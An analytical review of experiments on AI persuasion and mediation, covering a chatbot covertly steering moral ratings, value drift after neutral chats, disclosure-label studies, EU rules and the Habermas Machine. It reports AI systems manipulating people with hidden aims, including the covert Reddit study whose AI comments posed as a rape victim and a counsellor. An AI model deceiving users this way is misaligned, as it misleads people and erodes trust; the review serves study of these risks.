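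### A chatbot that pushed ratings both ways

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a covert persuader on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants read eight one-sentence stories, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each story, they spoke for five minutes with a chatbot that replied in text, and then rated the story again. Four of the conversations were about the story, and four were about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Forty-seven participants rated all eight stories again about two weeks later.

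The chatbot ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. In the moral conversations, it was instructed to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" while secretly steering the person's rating of an act. It argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. To make people stricter, it emphasised foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences. To make them more lenient, it emphasised motives, pressure and the chance to put things right. These are all reasonable considerations when judging an act, but Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation because the chatbot hid its purpose.

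| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row includes only 26 people because many never gave a low rating, so there was no need for the chatbot to make them stricter.

The effect on punishment was weak and inconsistent. On an index that combined arguments for leniency and strictness, people's punishment ratings moved slightly towards the chatbot's position right after the conversation, but two weeks later the difference from the neutral conversations had disappeared. Arguing for leniency had no clear effect at either point, and arguing for strictness had one only at the follow-up, when the average rating had risen from 3.23 to 4.25. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions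 targeted only immorality and that punishment is a separate judgement. But someone who really comes to see an act as less wrong would usually want a milder punishment for it, so the lack of a clear effect may mean that the change in judgement was shallow.

People rated the persuading and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that people's opinion of a chatbot gives little warning that it is trying to influence them. Teng and colleagues also take the ratings as a sign that participants did not notice the persuasion. But the ratings don't show whether people thought the chatbot was steering them, since someone can notice the steering and still like the chatbot.

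### Regression to the mean

The rule for choosing which way the chatbot argues makes these results hard to interpret. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, so an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a student's settled view of the teacher is 6, but on any day she is equally likely to answer 5, 6 or 7. If she answers 7, the chatbot argues for leniency. When she later answers again, her rating will average 6 even if she ignored the chatbot. She will appear to have moved one point in its direction, twice the immediate half-point shift that Teng and colleagues found.

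The neutral conversations do not automatically correct for this, because their average combines high and low first ratings and can stay the same while the high ratings fall and the low ones rise. The researchers' overall index of persuasion has the same problem. It counted any movement towards the chatbot's goal as positive in the moral conversations, but rises and falls cancelled out in the neutral ones.

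To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the neutral-conversation ratings into those that had started above 5 and those that had started below. Neither group moved noticeably right after the conversation, whereas the ratings the chatbot had tried to change did. For the push towards leniency, the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Regression therefore doesn't seem to explain the immediate shifts, perhaps because people still remembered the number they had given a few minutes earlier.

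Two weeks later, however, high ratings had also fallen after the neutral conversations. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted because the ratings the chatbot had pushed down held steady over the same period. But if those ratings held steady while high ratings fell after the neutral conversations, the difference between them shrank. Part of the apparent effect at two weeks would have happened without persuasion. The paper's claim that the effect grew stronger over time therefore has little support.

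The sample of 53 was large enough to detect a big immediate effect, as the researchers had planned. It was too small to measure the effect precisely, especially for the 26 people in the strictness condition, and small studies that find an effect often overestimate it. A better experiment would assign the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of the first rating. Regression to the mean would then affect both directions equally and cancel out of the comparison. This design would also properly test whether the chatbot can shift views in opposite directions, because it would push some people with the same starting view one way and some the other.

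### A thinking partner with no side

Most people who ask a chatbot about a personal dilemma use one that has no secret instructions, and Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied something closer to this ordinary use in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They had 200 American adults give advice on three real dilemmas from an online forum. In one, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation. In the third, a young man who cares for a disabled sibling has signed a tenancy agreement for a place two hours away.

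Everyone wrote advice on the first dilemma without AI. For the second, 150 people first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to act as thinking partners, without arguing for any value or recommending anything. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Everyone worked on the third dilemma without AI. The order of the dilemmas varied from person to person.

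After each task, people read 19 short descriptions of what someone cares about and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The descriptions covered four groups of values: openness to change (*OC*), self-enhancement (*SE*), which includes achievement and power, conservation (*CO*), which includes tradition and security, and self-transcendence (*ST*), which is mostly concern for others. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from the scores, so that they measured relative importance, and then calculated

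personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) ÷ 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) ÷ 10

Each group's weight is the number of descriptions in it. A positive result means someone values personal goals more than social ones.

All the groups started on the social side. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after conversations with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Nearly all of this came from self-enhancement. People rated concern for others about as highly as before, but achievement and status became relatively more important to them. By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

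People's advice did not become detectably more alike. Each person's advice resembled their own conversation more than someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so people did take ideas and words from the AI. But the conversations differed, and people took different things from them. Their rankings of the four groups of values did not converge either. With 50 people per group, the study could have missed a modest convergence.

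Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models may have passed on the individualistic outlook that other researchers have found in the models' answers. This is plausible, especially since three companies' models shifted people in almost the same direction, but the experiment did not test this explanation. People in the conversation groups also spent about four minutes longer on the task and had to put their thoughts into words. Typing for ten minutes about whether someone should take a better job might bring ambition to mind whatever the AI says. Adding a group that spent the same time writing notes alone would help separate the two explanations.

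### Influence from ordinary behaviour

*The AI's Poker Face* provides stronger evidence that a model's own leanings can affect opinions. After voice conversations with GPT-4o about feminism, people moved 0.37 points on the 11-point scale towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, even when the model had no assigned position. The control group recorded their own thoughts about the subject, so thinking aloud does not explain the shift.

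The model also argued better for the side it seemed to favour. When instructed to argue that feminism has not gone far enough, it addressed the stated reasons of 83 per cent of the people who disagreed. When instructed to argue that feminism has gone too far, it addressed the reasons of only about 25 per cent, and more often hedged or changed the subject. People found it about equally persuasive either way. Still, the difference in how well it argued complicates the opposite-direction test. If one model argues both sides and one side wins more people over, the reason may be the model's training rather than the merits of the position, or it may be that good arguments for the less successful side are harder to find.

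Writing assistants can influence people without a conversation. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose autocomplete tool favoured one side were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar effect in two later experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Rahman and colleagues note that the same suggestions moved attitudes more in an interactive assistant than as static text.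 One possible reason is that people infer what they believe partly from what they have written.

The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the experiments show what a biased assistant can do but don't measure how biased ordinary ones are. Ordinary models can also change what people appear to think. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. Heavy use of a language model raised the share of essays that took a neutral position by 68.9 per cent compared with writing without one. The writers' opinions may not have changed. If many people wrote letters to a government this way, officials could overestimate how moderate people are and how much they agree.

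### Whether an unintended drift is manufactured

The drift in the thinking-partner experiment was not manufactured agreement, because users all shifted in the same way and ended up no closer to one another. Presumably nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set out to make users more ambitious for ten minutes, but that alone would not rule out manufactured agreement, since a chatbot can produce it without anyone intending it.

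A shared drift could still change the outcome of a vote, even if it didn't last beyond the vote. Suppose a country is evenly split on a question that sets personal goals against duties to others, and everyone discusses it with an AI just before voting. If views follow a bell curve and all move 0.4 standard deviations in the same direction, the result changes from 50–50 to about 66–34. That result would look like a clear national preference, but it would fail the independence test. Using several companies' models would not help much if they all shifted views the same way.

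It is harder to tell whether people would have drifted towards personal goals whatever the merits of that view. The models may emphasise career and achievement in every dilemma, regardless of the merits. Or people giving advice may tend to overlook the interests of the person who asked, and a conversation may correct this. Researchers could test this by including dilemmas in which the self-interested choice is clearly worse. If people drifted towards personal goals just as much in those, the drift would come from the AI or the procedure rather than from better thinking.

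Another approach is to compare an AI's influence with that of a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts, answering the same survey before and afterwards. The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six ordinary chatbots, either about policy proposals from earlier polls (65 in all) or about travel. Opinions on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls among people who had discussed them, but not among those who had talked about travel.

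This is some reassurance that unintended influence need not be bad. But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, while it stayed about the same after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that a similar shift in opinion does not mean that people reasoned similarly. Their benchmark covers policies, and there is no comparable record of how people's basic values change after good deliberation.

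This evidence doesn't yet show that the drift towards personal goals was manufactured. Even if nobody planned it, that wouldn't show that the drift reflects people's considered opinion.

### Changed verdicts and changed values

People can change their judgement of an act, or their view of a policy, without changing their values. Teng and colleagues' stories were one sentence long, so readers had to imagine the rest. Suppose a woman rates the manager who promoted his relative at 8. The chatbot asks whether the owner might have pressured him, or whether the decision could be reversed. She then imagines a more forgivable case and lowers her rating to 7, though she dislikes favouritism as much as before.

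The dilemmas in Lyu and colleagues' experiments leave less room for this, because they state what will happen. But the researchers acknowledge that people may reject an act because they find the promised outcome unrealistic. If someone refuses to smother the baby because she doubts it would save the town, a chatbot can raise her utilitarian score by convincing her that it would, without making her care more about consequences. Still, a consistent shift across dilemmas about different subjects is better evidence of changed values than a few separate ratings of short stories.

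Rahman and colleagues asked about values more directly. They distinguish between a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years, and the values that are active while she makes a particular judgement. The quick return to normal suggests that the conversations affected only the active values. A temporary effect is less alarming than a lasting change of character, but it can matter just as much if she makes an irreversible decision in the meantime, such as signing a binding contract while ambition is on her mind.

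### Internalisation or memory

Lyu and colleagues take the persistence of their effect as a sign of "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". Politeness towards the chatbot is unlikely to explain it, since people gave their final answers alone, two weeks later. But they were answering the same 20 dilemmas, so someone might remember deciding that the baby's death was justified and repeat that answer to be consistent. Someone else might remember the argument and still find it convincing, which is much closer to internalisation, but their scores would be the same.

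Teng and colleagues also repeated the same stories at the follow-up. They suggest that AI influence may last longer than human influence, because an earlier study found that when people adjust their opinions to match a group's, they drift back within about three days. The comparison is weak because learning what other people think is different from discussing reasons for five minutes. A human who had discussed reasons with the participants for five minutes might have had an equally lasting effect.

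Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, and the effect they found disappeared within one task. This fits the suspicion that repeated questions make persuasion look more durable than it is, but does not prove it, because their models were not trying to persuade anyone and may have had a weaker effect to begin with.

Lyu and colleagues could improve their design by having people discuss ten of the dilemmas with the chatbot and judge the other ten without discussion. If people also became more utilitarian about the undiscussed dilemmas, and remained so two weeks later, memory of particular answers could not explain the change. Each group could then talk to the chatbot that argued for the other principle, since the reflection test requires people to hear the other side. If both groups adopted the principle of whichever chatbot they had talked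 to last, the two-week persistence would mean only that nobody had argued with them in the meantime.

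## Whether people still agree once told they are being persuaded

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum to find out how persuasive AI is among people who don't know they are in a study.

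### The covert experiment on Reddit

According to the team's anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The team randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

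Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and the specially trained model's 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. As in the levers study, information about the listener added almost nothing. The comparison with humans overstates the AI's advantage, because the 3 per cent is an average over all direct replies, including careless ones, while each AI comment had won a tournament. But the generic replies also did better than 96 per cent of a group of users who had each earned at least 30 deltas. A delta is a fairly weak sign of persuasion, because a poster can award one for a small change of view and the team did not check whether the changes lasted.

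The experiment became public because the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). The outcry that followed led the team not to publish its results. Reddit also banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher.

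404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum bans AI-generated comments. When the researchers had a model guess users' personal details, they falsely told it that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the team's defence that the subject was too important to leave unstudied and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

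### Invented lives as evidence

Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To find out how common such tactics were, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify all 1,532 comments the moderators released.

| Feature of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a study or a law | 75% |
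| Concedes or agrees with something | 73% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 65% |
| Claims a social, professional or personal identity for the writer | 43% |
| Uses a vivid case to suggest that something is common | 44% |

Earlier research on the same forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, but it covered other discussions, so the comparison is rough. The counts also don't show which tactics earned the deltas.

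They do help explain why people objected. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article saw no problem, because the effect was "based on the words that were written, not the source of them". That is reasonable for an argument anyone can check. The argument that paying physics teachers more than English teachers would cause resentment, for example, is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. But a comment that begins "I was assaulted, and reporting it made things worse" is evidence that this happened to at least one person only if that person exists. A language model has no personal experience, so every comment in the 65 per cent that appealed to it offered the poster a false reason.

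People can also object to the comments that contained nothing made up. Posters had asked for arguments from other members, under rules they could read, not from someone profiling them for an experiment. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University that studies online communities, was more worried about the forum itself. If members can no longer trust that they are talking to people, they have less reason to come and have their minds changed. A hidden AI does this damage whether its arguments are good or bad. The researchers said their method depended on people not knowing about it, which Rawls's publicity condition rules out.

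None of this shows whether the posters would have kept their new views. To find out, someone would have had to tell them what had happened and ask again, but the write-up includes only the deltas they awarded while the accounts were still secret.

### One chatbot, three disclosures

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr varied disclosure directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which the levers study had found large effects and used that study's most persuasive instructions, which were for the chatbot to win people over with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal. Participants knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They rated the policy on three sliders from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging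 two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot.

One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third group saw the same badge, plus a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. This group also saw the position the chatbot would argue for and the text of its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. The chatbot behaved the same way for all three groups, because its server received no information about which disclosure each person saw.

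| Disclosure | People | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no significant difference, but a study can easily miss a small effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided that any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They rejected both the hypothesis that the label lowered persuasion by 3.7 points or more and the hypothesis that it raised it by at least as much. This is equivalent to finding that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −3.7 and +3.7. After adjustment for people's starting views, the estimated effect was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label might still have reduced the chatbot's persuasive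 effect by about a sixth, but is unlikely to have reduced it by more.

The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it also argued back more, felt more manipulated and rated the chatbot as colder, though they were not significantly angrier. They stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than the group without a label.

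The study has several limits. It used one model and one set of instructions, on issues where persuasion was likely to work. It measured opinions only right after the conversation, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Participants also had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas a voter could close the window as soon as she read the card. The disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim together, so the study can't separate their effects. The instruction to conceal may have alarmed people more than the aim did. If so, a chatbot that was open about its purpose might have lost less of its influence.

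### When the label is news

The AI label probably failed because 98 per cent of participants knew that they had talked to a chatbot even without it. In the unlabelled group, 30 per cent wrongly remembered seeing a label. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when people who believe they are talking to a human discover that they aren't, which was the situation on Reddit.

The debunking experiments come closer to testing this. In one, Boissin and colleagues found no detectable difference between an "expert" and an AI. In later comments, 45 per cent of the people expecting an expert clearly described a person, and 21 per cent suspected an AI.

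For COVID-19 conspiracy theories, however, Ballot and colleagues found that belief fell by about 7 points when people knew their partner was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a human. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people are more cautious with AI when their health is at stake, or that attitudes towards chatbots have worsened. The difference may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group. But the excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief.

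Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) studied written arguments without a conversation and reached the conclusion in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In contrast, *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that warning labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in what the images implied by between 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while a statistic about hospital waiting times can be right or wrong whoever quotes it. The invented lives on Reddit were more like photographs, since they were evidence only if a real person had lived them. An honest label would have removed the evidence from many of those comments, and would probably have reduced the deltas they earned by far more than it reduced the British chatbot's effect.

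### Whether the surviving half is rational persuasion

About half of the British chatbot's effect remained when people knew its aim, though the true share may be smaller. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the shift might have happened without it. If that accounted for 2 points, the chatbot's own effect would have fallen from about 10.6 points to 4.3, leaving about 40 per cent. One in five people who saw the full disclosure failed to recall it correctly. Among those who recalled it correctly, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points, which would leave about a third.

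The shift that remained looks like rational persuasion in several respects. People knew who wanted to persuade them and how, had the instructions in front of them, and looked harder for flaws. An automated fact-check rated 96 per cent of the chatbot's claims as accurate, a much higher share than for the most persuasive models in the levers study. *Just the facts* likewise linked larger changes of mind in the conspiracy experiments to factual argument rather than to rapport or storytelling.

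But someone can know that a source is one-sided and still allow too little for it. A card that reveals the chatbot's aim doesn't supply the facts the chatbot left out, and she has no easy way to find out what they are. The chatbot might also have moved her just as far the other way with equally accurate facts. The experiment can't rule this out because it gave each policy only one advocate, so agreement that survives disclosure may still fail the opposite-direction test.

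A less comfortable interpretation of the lost half is that disclosure makes people discount good arguments along with bad ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In its experiment on economic misconceptions, the chatbot was instructed to stay truthful, and the strongest warning of party bias included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side. With this warning, the share of people with strongly held misconceptions who gave them up completely fell from 34 to 22 per cent. The photograph has no bearing on whether, for example, every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens, so at least some of these people rejected a good argument for a poor reason.

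Some discounting is correct, however, even when every fact is true. The median conversation in the British experiment contained seven checkable claims. Suppose there are 20 solid facts about a policy, 12 in favour and 8 against. An impartial adviser who picked seven at random would produce seven favourable ones only about once in a hundred times:

(12 choose 7) ÷ (20 choose 7) = 792 ÷ 77,520 ≈ 0.01

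A woman who hears seven favourable facts from a source she takes to be impartial can reasonably infer that nearly all the evidence points one way. If she learns that the source is an advocate, she should keep the facts but drop that inference, because an advocate can find seven favourable facts even when most of the evidence points the other way. A careful listener would keep part of her change of opinion and give up the rest, as participants did on average. But blanket distrust of advocates could produce the same average, and the experiment can't distinguish it from careful listening. Researchers could test this by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones, with and without the disclosure. If disclosure makes people more discerning, weak arguments should lose most of their effect and strong ones only a little.

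### A general warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning, which is simpler than a disclosure. Before a conversation with an AI model, some of the 3,208 American participants read that such models can sound confident without being balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. In the first of two experiments, the model argued about housing, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, it argued about one of 15 subjects, including the death penalty, same-sex marriage and traditional family roles. The model normally opposed the participant's starting view.

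The warning reduced attitude change by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60), but this figure is less certain than the interval suggests. When the researchers pooled points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which unwarned people moved on average. That average was itself very uncertain, and part of it was probably regression to the mean. Removing that part would make the proportional reduction larger. The warning clearly weakened persuasion, but it is harder to say whether it did so by a quarter or a half.

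In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, which was not a significant difference. Reminding people that a chatbot may be an advocate seems to be enough to reduce the shift. The label in the British experiment did not include this reminder.

A general warning is an easy way to protect people, but it might also make them resist good arguments, since it applies equally to an honest adviser and a propagandist. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in AI, which is somewhat reassuring. They also found that the warning's effect did not vary significantly across topics or between factual and emotional appeals, so there is no sign yet that it made people more selective. Every model in their experiments had instructions to persuade, and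 they want future work to check whether warnings also weaken accurate and helpful advice.

Agreement reached under a warning is worth more if warnings teach people to ask what an adviser has left out. But if warnings just make people harder to persuade, citizens of a country that used AI to help settle its values would end up closer to their original views, whether or not those views were right.

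### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule addresses the kind of deception that took place on Reddit, but it doesn't require anyone to reveal what a chatbot is meant to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label modelled on the rule, and it did not reduce the chatbot's influence. Their participants were British, so the experiment tested the reasoning behind the rule rather than its effect on EU citizens.

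Article 5 of the same law bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive methods to distort people's behaviour, but only if they do so by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The British chatbot hid its aim, which Susser and colleagues would call manipulation. However, nearly all its claims were accurate, and a regulator would struggle to show that a 12-point change of opinion about a policy had significantly harmed anyone. A change in someone's values may not lead to any particular decision for years.

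The EU's political advertising regulation (2024/900) comes closer to the disclosure that worked. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor, and a sponsor that used personal data to target people must explain the main targeting criteria and the logic behind them. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, however, the regulation does not cover AI chatbots. They propose extending the same idea to chatbots, so that a persuasive one would have to disclose its aim and instructions as well as the fact that it is an AI.

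Campaigns have little reason to make full disclosures voluntarily. Full disclosure halved the effect, and people who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. A sponsor could also disclose a harmless purpose and pursue another, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest statement of purpose would not cover influence that nobody intended. The models in the thinking-partner experiment had no instructions to make people more ambitious, so their developers would have had no such purpose to disclose.

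In the imaginary country, the company behind the advisers could display "You are talking to an AI" above every conversation, tell only true stories about dying patients and run no political advertisements. In the EU, this would probably comply with all three rules, but users would still not know which answer the company wanted them to reach.

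## AI mediators that draft statements a group can accept

An AI mediator collects the opinions of people who disagree and drafts a statement that all of them might accept. It has no conclusion to argue for, whereas a persuasive chatbot argues for one that its sponsor can disclose or hide. The best-known mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about unforced agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

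### From five opinions to one statement

The machine usually works with groups of about five people, who never speak to each other. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly drafts 16 candidate statements for the whole group. A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The machine then treats the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.

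Suppose five neighbours discuss whether doctors may help dying patients end their lives, and the machine drafts only three statements. "Permit" would let doctors help any dying adult who asks. "Safeguards" would allow this only after two independent doctors have checked that nobody is pressuring the patient. "Care first" would keep the ban and improve care for the dying.

| Member | Opinion | Predicted ranking |
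|---|---|---|
| Asha | Dying people should decide for themselves | Permit, Safeguards, Care first |
| Ben | His father died in pain | Permit, Safeguards, Care first |
| Carla | In favour, but worried about mistakes | Safeguards, Permit, Care first |
| Dan | Families will press frail patients | Care first, Safeguards, Permit |
| Ewa | Killing is wrong even when someone asks for it | Care first, Safeguards, Permit |

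The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. Carla, Dan and Ewa prefer Safeguards to Permit, and Asha, Ben and Carla prefer it to Care first, so Safeguards wins both comparisons by three votes to two. A candidate that beats all the others wins, so Safeguards is chosen. On first choices alone, it would come last, behind a tie between Permit and Care first. If no candidate beats all the others, the method compares the strength of chains of victories. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which matters because a language model may write the same thing several ways.

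In the experiments, the machine repeated this procedure to produce several winners, which the participants then ranked themselves. Their top choice came back to them for private criticism. Here, Dan might ask for more money for hospices, and Ewa might object that the draft treats killing as a matter of paperwork. The machine then drafts again, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques:

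"Most of us would let doctors help a dying patient end their life after independent checks. Some of us think this is always wrong, and no doctor should have to take part. All of us want better care for the dying."

All five neighbours could endorse that.

### How far it reduced division

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to write statements. These mediators received some training and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

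Participants' criticism improved the drafts. In three further samples, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements the machine wrote with and without being given those critiques. People ranked the statements written with the critiques higher.

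Tessler and colleagues measured division by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. After mediation, the average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such change in every five groups. In one of the samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The measure doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a complete change of side.

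Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their groups became no less divided. These people also wrote no critiques, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of mediation. But nobody wrote critiques for the human mediators either, and in an exploratory analysis views converged about as much in the rounds the human mediators won. A good shared draft may therefore be what reduces division, whoever writes it.

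### Minority views

The researchers also used software that places a text on a line between agreement and disagreement. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in where the first statements fell on the line, which matched their share of the group. That weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, evidently because of the dissenters' critiques.

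People's views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A dissenter could therefore get a sentence into the statement and still end up agreeing with the majority.

The Habermas Machine's treatment of minorities may also depend on how large the group is and how equal its members are. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested ordinary language models as summarisers of 1,000 opinions at once and found that every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI passed on the junior's views, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, partly because the seniors discounted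 messages they thought came from a machine. Across all versions of the experiment, including one without AI, the groups followed the seniors' preferences 80 per cent of the time. The Habermas Machine's private procedure might avoid some of these problems, since members don't see who wrote what.

### A test with a citizens' assembly

In spring 2023, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Groups again became less divided, and on five of the questions, opinion across the whole assembly shifted in one direction.

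| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was weaker, and views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues suggest that deliberation helped shared perspectives emerge. But every group used the same machine, so a consistent slant in its drafts could also have moved separate groups in the same direction. The shifts may therefore fail the independence test.

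The researchers checked for such a lean and found no significant link between how often a group's drafts favoured a position and how many members moved towards it. But the estimated slope was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one twice as large as the estimate. The check also measured only which side a draft favoured, so it could have missed a draft that was balanced but left out an important consideration.

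### Where agreement could still be manufactured

The Habermas Machine works much like the most effective training method in the levers study, in which a second model picked the reply most likely to change the listener's mind. In the Habermas Machine, the second model instead predicts how much people will agree with a statement given the opinions they have just written, so the machine fits the statement to their existing opinions. Michael Henry Tessler made a similar point in Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024), saying that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator".

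This helps with the opposite-direction test. A group of five people like Ewa would presumably get a statement against assisted dying, so the outcome depends on what the members think and not on a sponsor's instructions. But a system that selects for approval can also choose a statement that resolves nothing. Suppose the machine adds a fourth candidate, "Dignity", which reads "Dying people deserve dignity, good care and respect for their wishes." Dan and Ewa rank it first. Asha and Ben, who dislike extra checks, rank it just below Permit, and Carla ranks it just below Safeguards. Dignity now beats Safeguards by four to one, Permit by three to two and Care first by five to none, so it wins the election even though it doesn't address what the law should be.

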